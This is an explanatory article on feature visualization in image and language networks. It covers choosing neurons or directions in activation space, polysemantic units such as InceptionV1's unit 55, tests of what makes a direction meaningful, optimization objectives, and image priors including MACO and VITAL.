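# Choosing Directions and Objectives for Visualizing Neural Networks

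## Activation space and the question left open in 2017

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks a part of a trained network, then creates inputs that make it respond strongly or finds such inputs in a collection. For a network that classifies photographs, the results are pictures, such as curved lines for a part in an early layer or something like a dog's head for a part in a later one. The user must choose what quantity to make large, how to keep the image from turning into noise, how many different pictures to show, and which part of the network to look at. The last choice is hard because a layer offers infinitely many candidates besides its neurons.

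### Neurons, channels and directions

An image classifier passes a photograph through a series of layers, each of which computes a set of numbers from the previous layer's output. Each number is the activation of one neuron, or unit. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a layer applies each of its small detectors at every position in the picture. The copies of one detector form a channel, so a neuron is one channel at one position. In practice, though, "unit 55" usually means all of channel 55.

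The usual way to make a picture for a neuron is to start from random noise and make many small changes to the image to raise the neuron's activation. The program finds each change by computing the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel. The alternative is to run a large set of real photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations.

Both procedures work equally well on combinations of neurons. The activations of all the neurons in a layer for one input form that input's activation vector. The space of all possible activation vectors is the layer's activation space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a vector of length 1. An input's score on a direction is the dot product of its activation vector with the direction, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A single neuron is the special case where the direction has a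 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and photographs of cats give the activation vector (4, 3), cars (4, 0) and dogs (0, 3). The direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A cat photograph's score along this direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8.

| Photographs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 4 | 3 | 4.8 |
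| Cars | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Dogs | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

Neither neuron's activation is enough to distinguish cats from both cars and dogs, but the two activations together are. Neuron 1 has the same value for cats and cars, and neuron 2 has the same value for cats and dogs. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), cats score 4.8 while cars and dogs each score 2.4, so any threshold between those values separates cats from the other two.

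The example also shows two limits of the idea. First, more than one direction can rank cats highest. The direction (0.8, 0.6) also does so, with scores of 5.0 for cats, 3.2 for cars and 1.8 for dogs. Second, a score depends on both the kind of input and the strength of the response. A car photograph that produced an unusually strong response, with activation vector (8, 0), would score 4.8 on (0.6, 0.8), the same as the cats.

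Neurons are only a few of the infinitely many directions in activation space. The usual reason for starting with them is that the network's arithmetic treats them differently from other directions. A neuron typically sums its inputs and then passes the sum through its own nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step acts only along the neuron axes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls such axes a privileged basis and holds that a single neuron can be meaningful only in a layer that has one. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

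### Unit 55 and what its discoverers did not know

The mixture of cats and cars also occurs in a real network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the standard article on the method, studied GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1), a convolutional classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They optimized several images at once for unit 55 in layer mixed4e, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from one another. The resulting images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. They concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

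Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, returned to the same unit and rejected the idea that it detects some subtle property shared by cats and cars, since the optimized images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, each recognizable as what it was. (Their list has cat legs where the earlier one has foxes, so descriptions of even a well-known unit can differ.) They call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. The paper's favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons.

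Like unit 55, many units respond to more than one kind of input. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows another unit of InceptionV1, number 233 in the layer inception5a, that responds to dog noses and metal poles. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues came closest to carrying out the two-neuron example on a real network. They studied neuron 35 in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet, which responds to apples and to sports scenes. They used the activation vectors of the neuron's top images to compute two directions in the layer's 2,048-dimensional space. The images that scored highest on each direction separated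 cleanly into apples and sports.

None of this was settled in 2017. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert listed a range of objectives, from one neuron up to a whole layer or an output class, and wrote that the field was only beginning to understand which of them are interesting. They also wrote that the terms that push images apart can take many forms and that "we don't have much understanding of their benefits yet". They had seen such a term put eyes into pictures where they did not belong.

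"Feature Visualization" reports trying a few directions. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic, and some random directions also gave interpretable pictures, though less often than neurons did. But the paper's strongest admission is that there was "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful directions exist at all. Even with many meaningful directions, it would still be unclear how they interact, since interpolating between two reveals little about a layer in which hundreds are active together. This problem is more basic than not knowing which objectives or diversity terms to use, which may make the pictures worse, because it leaves open whether the pictures represent anything in particular.

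### Four meanings of "meaningful"

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "meaningful" in several senses. They have called a direction meaningful because people can name what it responds to, because the name correctly predicts its response to new inputs, because the network uses the direction to produce its output, or because another method or training run finds it again. These are separate claims and need separate evidence.

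The easiest test of a neuron or direction is whether its most activating inputs suggest a name, but this is also the easiest test to pass. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model. On a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, they were about dated historical events, and on novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each set of sentences suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the three names differ. Across four collections of text, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each, and random directions misled the annotators about as readily as neurons did. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes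 part of the problem to looking only at the most activating inputs, which misses the many inputs that fit the name but don't activate the neuron.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a neuron's name predicts when the neuron is active. GPT-4 had written the names for neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and the researchers sampled 300 names from the best-scoring 0.6 percent. On average, the neuron was active for 64 percent of the sentences that fit its name, and the name fit 50 percent of the sentences that activated the neuron. One neuron named "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday.

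Names with excellent scores could do so badly because the original score came from ten text excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. For example, a neuron that responds only to "2000" might be named "the years 2000 and 2001". The name is wrong half the time, but the mistake goes undetected unless one of the five random excerpts contains "2001", which is very unlikely.

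Labels for units in image networks have similar problems. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) describes testing a label on new pictures of the named object, counting a unit as activated when it exceeds 80 percent of its maximum activation. Neuron 62 had the proposed label "sideboard", but only about 21 percent of sideboard pictures activated it; the label "buffet" later passed the test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead uses each candidate label as a prompt for an image generator. It then rescales the neuron's average response to each set of generated images, so that the label with the strongest response scores 1 and the one with the weakest scores 0. Because these scores only rank the candidates against each other, they cannot show that the right label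 was missing from the list.

Whether a network uses a direction is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set the activations of single units to zero in image networks and measured the damage. They compared it with each unit's class selectivity, defined as (m − r) / (m + r), where m is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average over all other classes. A unit with a value of 1 is active for only one class, which makes it very easy to name. Selectivity hardly predicted damage in a small network for handwritten digits (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks for the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. However, *Towards falsifiable interpretability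 research* (2020) points out that removing units one at a time cannot show whether the presence of selectivity helps a network, and that experiments which removed many units together suggested a mild benefit. Leavitt and Morcos then penalized selectivity during training and found that networks do not need it.

The same gap between naming and use appears in newer methods. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts the 65,536 latents of one such dictionary, for the image encoder CLIP, by whether they had a clear concept and whether changing them steered the output of a model that describes images. It found that 19.87 percent had a clear concept but little effect, 25.03 percent had an effect but no clear concept, and 18.84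 percent had both. If the remaining latents had neither, then 49 percent of the latents with a clear concept steered the output, against 41 percent of those without one, so a clear concept is only a weak guide to a latent's effect.

Whether a direction can be found again is an older question. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether image networks with different random starting weights learn the same features, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, found such networks less alike than people commonly expected. The same question applies to sparse autoencoders trained on a single fixed network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that just 30 percent of 131,000 latents were shared. The figure depends heavily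 on the set-up. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a smaller model, GPT-2, and used a looser rule for matching latents. The average latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The latents that almost never reappeared still received readable descriptions, often of word fragments or punctuation. As a group, they spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, though their individual directions differed.

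Good scores on other tests do not settle the question either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens for the language model Gemma-2-2B rebuilt activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 percent of its latents closely matched a latent in the reference. In several settings, automatic descriptions of latents predicted their activations better for autoencoders trained on less data.

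Some units do well on all four counts, and the best-documented case in Olah and colleagues is the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Images optimized for these units show curves, and synthetic curves activate them only near the expected angle. Later units for circles and spirals take input from them as expected, and similar units appear in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. Olah and colleagues called the evidence across networks anecdotal, and they could not rule out that some other, rare input also activates the units. A curve is also about the simplest thing a unit could detect beyond a straight edge, so these results may not carry over to the layers where unit 55 is found.

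Researchers have not agreed on which test should take priority when the tests conflict. For Olah and colleagues, a meaningful feature genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds the causal condition that raising or suppressing the feature should change behaviour associated with the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls "semantically meaningful features" a vague notion and argues that each assumption about how the data arose amounts to a different criterion for a good feature.

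The criterion for choosing directions affects which ones a researcher finds. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe two latents from the language model Gemma 2. One, in layer 8, responds reliably to the word "primary", but amplifying it has no useful effect, and the text eventually collapses into repetitions of "school". The other, in layer 22, had an input score of zero, meaning that none of the words that most activated it were among those it promotes, but amplifying it produces fluent sentences about hair. Choosing latents by the inputs that activate them would favour the "primary" latent and miss the one for hair. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times better.

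## What the optimizer is asked to maximize

After choosing a neuron or direction, a researcher still has to decide how to measure an image's effect on it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as finding the image x that maximizes L(x) − λR(x), where L is the objective, R is an image prior that penalizes unnatural images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that this problem is generally non-convex, which means it can have many separate peaks. The search may stop at a local peak rather than at the best possible image, and different random starts can give different pictures for the same objective.

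### From one neuron to a whole layer

In the formulas below, h(p, k) is the activation of channel k at position p, and h(p) is the activation vector at that position. S(c) is the classifier's score for class c, v is a direction, and a is an activation vector recorded from a real image.

| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the picture can show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | h(p, k) | What excites one detector at one place |
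| Channel | Σ h(p, k) over all positions p | What excites the same detector anywhere |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Σ h(p, k)² over all p and k | What excites the layer in any way at all |
| Direction | h(p) · v | What excites a chosen combination of neurons |
| Class logit | S(c) | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | exp S(c) / Σ exp S(j) over all classes j | Evidence for the class and against its rivals |
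| Inversion | −‖h(p) − a‖² | What information the layer keeps about an image |

A neuron receives input from only one patch of the image, so its objective leaves the rest unconstrained. The channel objective sums activations across the whole picture, and *Feature Visualization* used it for most of its images. Each additional curve raises the sum for a curve-detecting channel, so the optimizer tends to fill the picture with curves. The number of curves may come from the summing rather than from anything the channel detects. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists repetitive patterns among the main faults of existing methods.

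DeepDream, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, maximizes the sum of the squared activations in a layer. The derivative of a square is proportional to the number being squared, so a neuron with activation 3 has three times the weight of a neuron with activation 1 in the next step. The optimizer therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in the starting image.

This objective cannot help anyone choose a direction, because the sum of squared activations is the squared length of the activation vector, which is the same for any set of perpendicular axes. The cat photographs in the earlier example had the activation vector (4, 3), and 4² + 3² = 25. Along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same vector has scores of 4.8 and −1.4, whose squares also add up to 25.

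### Logits and probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes one unrestricted number for each class c, the logit S(c). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To visualize a class, a researcher can maximize either its logit or its probability.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) maximizes a class's logit, with a penalty on large pixel values. It gave what became the standard reason for not maximizing the probability, which is that an optimizer can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. Suppose three classes each have a logit of 1, and so a probability of one third. Raising the target's logit to 2 raises its probability to e² / (e² + 2e), or about 0.58. Lowering the other two logits to 0 instead gives the target the same probability,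 e / (e + 2), even though the image contains no more evidence for the target than before.

The derivatives of the log probability, S(c) − log Σ exp S(j), measure the strength of this incentive. The log probability rises at a rate of 1 − P(c) as the target's logit increases, and falls at a rate of P(j) as the logit of a rival j increases. In a classifier with 1,000 equally likely classes, those rates are 0.999 for the target and 0.001 for each of the 999 rivals, so the rivals' combined rate equals the target's.

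*Feature Visualization* also found that logits gave better-looking images, but it offered another possible explanation, that softmax is harder to optimize through. As the target class's logit increases, its probability P(c) rises at a rate of P(c) × (1 − P(c)). This rate is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when the probability is 0.001 or 0.999, so the optimizer gets very little gradient at either end. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) shows this happening near a probability of 1 with adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Further optimization kept raising their logits while the softmax output stayed the same.

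The usual remedy is to work with the logarithm of the probability, using the LogSumExp function, log Σ exp S(j). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that this seemed no better than using raw probabilities. Their result is weak evidence against the optimization explanation, because the derivative of log P(c) is the derivative of P(c) divided by P(c), so at any given image both point the same way and differ only in size. Adam, the article's standard optimizer, rescales its steps and largely removes differences in size. If the comparison used Adam, the logarithm may have changed very little, and the result leaves both explanations open.

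"Feature Visualization" adds that very strong image priors fix the problem whatever its cause, and that probabilities can then be a principled objective. If a model supplies the probability of an image, log p(x), then log p(x) + log P(c | x) is the log probability of the image given the class, up to a constant.

Maximizing a class logit also has a drawback, because the objective doesn't include the other classes. Görgün and colleagues tested ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on pictures that two existing methods had made by maximizing its class logits. ResNet50 assigned only 21 percent of one method's pictures and 29 percent of the other's to the intended class. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, the figures were 60 and 66 percent. Görgün and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features in the pictures cause the errors. A probability objective would have given a lower score to any image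 that activated another class more strongly.

Studies of attribution, which asks which parts of an image affect the output, reveal another weakness of logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add the same amount, t, to every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But t depended on units in one corner of a late layer, so heatmaps computed from the logits moved to that corner of the image, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. The same alteration should affect feature visualization, since an optimizer could raise any class's logit by raising t. The network was altered deliberately, so this does not show that ordinary networks have the problem. However, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*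 (2023) argues that logits are an intermediate step and not the intended output, because the usual training loss compares the correct answers only with the probabilities.

The choice between logits and probabilities also depends on what the visualization is meant to show. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compared attribution maps for similar classes, such as breeds of dog. The maps looked much alike when computed from logits but rather different when computed from probabilities. By analogy, the logit is the natural objective for seeing what counts as evidence for a beagle, whereas the probability is better suited to seeing what separates a beagle from other dogs.

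### Strength and angle

The usual objective for a direction v inside the network is the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector. It equals ‖h‖ ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and v, so a large activation can offset poor alignment. This is why the car photograph in the earlier example, which had an unusually strong activation, could tie with the cats.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which makes pictures of averaged activation vectors from InceptionV1, puts more emphasis on the angle. It multiplies the dot product by the cosine n times:

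(h · v) × cosⁿ θ = (h · v) × [(h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)]ⁿ = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

With n = 0, this is the ordinary dot product. With n = 1, the cats score 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.6 and the strong car photograph scores 4.8 × 0.6 = 2.9, so they no longer tie.

Larger values of n can reverse a ranking. For example, if v = (1, 0) and two candidate images have activation vectors (10, 10) and (6, 0), the first has the larger dot product with v but lies at 45 degrees to it (cosine 0.707). The second points exactly along v.

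| n | Score of (10, 10) | Score of (6, 0) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | (10, 10) |
| 1 | 7.07 | 6 | (10, 10) |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | (6, 0) |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6 | (6, 0) |

Which ranking is better depends on what v stands for. If v is a single neuron, (10, 10) excites it more strongly, and the cosine factor penalizes the image only because another neuron is active too. With a large n, the picture would then show what excites this neuron and little else, rather than simply what excites it. If v is an activation vector recorded from a photograph, its zeros are part of the description, so (6, 0) is the closer match.

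Researchers have not settled on one objective. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use (h · v) / ‖h‖ for directions learned from labelled examples. They give v a length of 1, so this equals the cosine similarity between h and v and ignores the length of h. Activation vectors of (0.01, 0) and (6, 0) would both get the maximum score of 1 on v = (1, 0). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) instead uses a loss called "dot-cossim" to visualize its concept directions.

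Even the atlas's own code departs from its formula. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook written to reproduce the article's results, sets n to 4 and doesn't let the cosine factor fall below 0.1. The formula needs such a floor when n is odd, since it would otherwise give (−6, 0) the same score as (6, 0) for n = 1. But the notebook's "cosine" averages the products of the entries instead of adding them, as a dot product would, and doesn't divide by the length of v. Whenever the result is below 0.1, the floor replaces it with 0.1, and the objective becomes a multiple of the plain dot product. The notebook may therefore produce different pictures from the formula.

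### Inversion and whitening

The atlas treats an activation vector as a direction, which is a loose form of inversion. Strict inversion searches for an image whose activation vector h matches a given vector a, by minimizing the squared distance ‖h − a‖². This expands to ‖h‖² − 2(h · a) + ‖a‖². Since ‖a‖² is fixed, minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing h · a − ‖h‖²/2, a dot product with a penalty on the length of h.

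The penalty prevents exaggeration. If a is the cat vector (4, 3), an image that reproduces it exactly has a dot product of 25 with a. An image with activation vector (8, 6) has a dot product of 50 and the same cosine of 1, but its vector is at a distance of 5 from a. The direction objectives would rank the second image higher, while strict inversion would reject it.

Fel and colleagues use inversion to study which information a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, keeps and which it discards. If visibly different images produce nearly the same activations, the layer has lost most of the difference between them. Each inversion covers only one input, but the activation atlas was an attempt to get a broader view by averaging vectors from many photographs.

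"Activation Atlas" also reports that whitening the activation space helped. Some neurons typically have much larger activations than others, and many rise and fall together, so the recorded activation vectors form a stretched cloud. Whitening rescales the space to remove the stretching. The notebook multiplies the activations of each pair of neurons, averages the products over many recorded vectors, and collects the averages in a matrix C. It then replaces v with C⁻¹v in the objective.

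Suppose that the squared activation averages 100 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2 and, for simplicity, that the product of their activations averages 0. The vector v = (10, 1) then has both neurons at a typical strength. Without whitening, an image with activation vector (12, 0) scores 120 and an exact match to v scores 101, so the optimizer can do well while ignoring neuron 2. Whitening changes the direction to (0.1, 1), and the exact match then scores higher, at 2 compared with 1.2 for the first image.

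This gives one plausible reason for the improvement, but the authors wrote that they "don't yet fully understand this phenomenon". The improvement is harder to explain because the notebook whitens v but measures the length of h in the original space. In the example, (10, 1) and (1, 10) have the same original length, but their whitened dot products are 2 and 10.1, so the notebook's method would strongly favour (1, 10), although v is (10, 1). If the lengths were whitened as well, the cosines would be 1 for (10, 1) and 0.71 for (1, 10), so (10, 1), the exact match, would score higher on angle. The optimizer can reach only activation vectors that some image produces, which may reduce this problem in practice.

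### Comparing objectives

A fair comparison would use the same directions, image prior and starting images, and change only the objective. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The atlas article says the cosine factor and whitening helped, but gives no measurements.

*VITAL* comes closest to testing maximization itself, because it replaces maximization with matching the activations of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues use the photograph patches that most excite an internal neuron, or random photographs of a class. They record the activations of each channel in several layers, then optimize a new image until its activations have a similar distribution. They compare distributions by sorting both sets of values and measuring the differences between values of the same rank. Many repeated patterns would produce too many high values, so the method discourages them unless the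 photographs contain them too. For internal neurons, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the target, so that the image for a neuron that responds to animal ears isn't full of grass.

The researchers then used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to classify each picture. For pictures made from ResNet50, CLIP's top prediction was correct 67 percent of the time with *VITAL*, compared with 13 percent for the logit-maximizing method of Fel and colleagues and 69 percent for real photographs. The photographs used in *VITAL* provide a strong image prior as well as a new objective, so some of the gain could come from their natural colours and textures. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

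### Several neurons at once

The sum of two neurons' activations is also a direction objective, because it equals the dot product with (0.707, 0.707) up to a constant factor. The black-and-white mosaic in *Feature Visualization* is therefore a picture of a single direction halfway between two neurons. The sum doesn't require both neurons to be active, since (10, 0) and (5, 5) both add up to 10. Under the cosine-weighted objective with n = 1, they score 5 and 7.07, so the image that excites both neurons scores higher.

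Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, extended the sum to the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction, then tested whether the classifier would give the optimized image the same class as the original photograph. It did for 92 percent of images with ResNet-50, but for only 11 percent with a vision transformer. When they replaced the neurons with six latents from a sparse autoencoder, the figure rose to 99 percent for the transformer and fell to 83 percent for ResNet-50. The form of the objective and the image prior were the same in both tests, so the usefulness of a sum depends heavily on what the researcher adds up. *SALVE* (2025) also uses latents but optimizes an image for one at a time, with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

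Interpolation moves gradually from one channel to another. The optimizer maximizes (1 − t) times the first channel's activation plus t times the second's, producing a separate image for each of several values of t between 0 and 1. If each image is optimized independently, eyes and other landmarks can change position from one image to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore added a term that encourages similar activations in lower layers, and built the images partly from shared components. Both changes make the sequence easier to follow, but they also make it smoother, so a gradual transition is poor evidence that the network blends the two features gradually.

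Neither method scales to the combinations that occur in a working layer. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 has 512 channels, which form 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples, and a single activation vector can have hundreds of active neurons. Even a picture of every pair would not show whether a third neuron changes how two others interact. The activation atlas avoids the search by sampling combinations that real photographs produce. However, "Activation Atlas" acknowledges that this loses the compositional structure, since a picture of a whole activation vector does not show which directions combined to produce it.

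## How the search for an image is constrained

With any of these objectives, an optimizer that can set every pixel freely usually returns fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. The image prior is meant to prevent this, and most of the well-known papers on the method up to 2017 introduced a new prior.

### Where the noise comes from

*Feature Visualization* suggests that layers that shrink the image are an important part of the explanation for the noise, but not all of it. Many convolutional layers move their detectors several pixels at a time. In one dimension, a detector three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 affect two outputs while pixels 2, 4 and 6 affect only one, so the derivative tends to be larger at every second pixel. Each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the derivatives, and so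 do pooling layers, which summarize small patches. Over thousands of steps, the pattern builds up in the image.

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples. Suppose a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, although no single change is visible. An optimizer that follows the derivatives finds such changes easily. Fel and colleagues note that these patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which supports the connection between the two.

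### From free search to real photographs

The available constraints range from none at all to a search restricted to existing photographs.

| Constraint | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the derivatives of the pixels | Noise that resembles no real input |
| Frequency penalty | Penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Loses real edges along with the noise |
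| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step | Loses detail that depends on exact position, angle or size |
| Learned generator | Searches only among images that a second model can produce | Content that comes from the second model |
| Dataset search | Picks the photographs with the highest activations | Content that merely accompanies the cause |

A frequency penalty penalizes sharp edges more than gradual ones. If the penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbours, a jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change spread over ten equal steps adds 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The optimizer therefore tends to produce a soft edge even where the neuron responds to a sharp one. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its stronger edges, reduces the problem slightly.

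Random transformations suppress fine noise because it depends on exact alignment. Shifting a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels by one pixel reverses it, so a detector that it previously excited now receives the opposite input. The same shift barely changes a shape 40 pixels wide. At each of 2,560 steps, the recipe in "Feature Visualization" shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

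A learned generator, which acts as a strong prior, turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic image G(z). The optimizer then adjusts z instead of the pixels. These images look the most like photographs, but their realism makes them harder to interpret because it leaves the reader unsure which parts matter to the neuron. For example, a neuron might respond only to floppy ears, while the generator has learned to draw ears only on whole dogs, usually on grass. The image would then show a dog on a lawn, with no sign that the neuron ignores the lawn. With a weak prior, the same neuron might yield a tangle of ear-like curves that matches no animal, leaving the reader unsure what real input the image corresponds to.

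### Changing the coordinates of the search

The Fourier transform F describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of brightness to pixel-sized ripples. Instead of adjusting pixels, the optimizer can adjust the waves:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here z holds the adjustable numbers, w holds a fixed weight for each frequency, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Broad waves get larger weights because photographs contain more of them. Suppose a broad wave has a weight of 10, a fine wave has a weight of 1, and the objective is equally sensitive to both. The weight multiplies the change twice, once in the derivative for z and once when z is turned back into an image, so a plain gradient step changes the broad wave 100 times as much as the fine one.

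This technique, called preconditioning, changes how fast the optimizer moves in each direction. This affects which of the objective's peaks it tends to reach, but does not move the peaks themselves. "Feature Visualization" also uses colour coordinates that are uncorrelated in the training photographs. The pictures looked much better and developed faster, although according to the article, a fair comparison is difficult because each version needs its own settings.

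It is unclear whether preconditioning is also a prior. Images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that ordinary optimization is just slow. But preconditioning still seemed to reduce the noise when every other constraint was removed. If the search has not converged, the number of steps is also a hidden constraint, because stopping early leaves out patterns that the optimizer would have added later.

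### MACO: fixed magnitudes

Preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies in an image but does not limit how strong they become. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, and found much more high-frequency energy in them than in photographs. They did not see this excess in images from older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO (magnitude-constrained optimization), prevents the excess with a hard constraint.

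Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and people recognize objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore takes the magnitudes from photographs and optimizes only the phases:

1. Average the magnitudes of many photographs at each frequency, giving r = E|F(x)|.
2. Build an image from these magnitudes and a set of phases φ, as x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)).
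3. Crop a random part of the image (about a quarter of it on average), resize it and add slight noise.
4. Compute the objective and adjust φ to raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 256 steps in the published experiments.

The program also averages the pixel derivatives over the run and uses them to make the less important areas of the picture transparent. The constraint gives every picture the same mix of coarse and fine detail, whether the neuron responds to narrow stripes or to clear sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing some features, including misleading cues that a network has learned, may require images outside the natural spectrum.

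The comparison used 500 class images per method on three networks. Six other classifiers assigned between 48 and 97 percent of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 percent for the Fourier method. MACO also scored better on FID, which measures the distance between two sets of images in the feature space of a separate network (lower means more alike), though the margin was sometimes small (312.7 against 318.2 on a ResNet). In a separate experiment, MACO's images were also more helpful to human participants than the Fourier method's.

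Another test, on one transformer, FlexiViT, removed parts of each method. "Distance" here means how far the images are, inside the network, from photographs of their class.

| Method | Distance | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| MACO without them | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without them | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

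For both methods, transformations made the images more natural but cut the logit by more than half, which shows the trade-off between realism and activation. It is also unclear from the table how much the fixed magnitudes contribute by themselves. Without transformations, MACO has a slightly better distance than the Fourier method and a slightly worse FID. MACO is clearly better only with the crops and noise, which differ from the transformations used for the Fourier method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the magnitudes.

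Görgün and colleagues later ran both methods as baselines for VITAL, which gives a more independent comparison because neither method was their own. They tested five networks. CLIP recognized only 4 to 18 percent of MACO's images, but on every network this was more than for the Fourier method, whose rates ranged from 2 to 10 percent. MACO's FID was better than the Fourier method's on two networks and worse on three. Görgün and colleagues made smaller images than Fel and colleagues had, which may account for some of the difference.

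### VITAL: matched activations

VITAL's comparison with reference photographs can be written as a formula. For one channel, let z₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th smallest activation in the new image and r₍ᵢ₎ the average i-th smallest activation in the reference photographs. With n positions per channel, the loss to be minimized is

(1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎)², added up over channels and layers, plus α₁ TV(x) + α₂ ‖x‖

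The last two terms are conventional penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels and on large pixel values.

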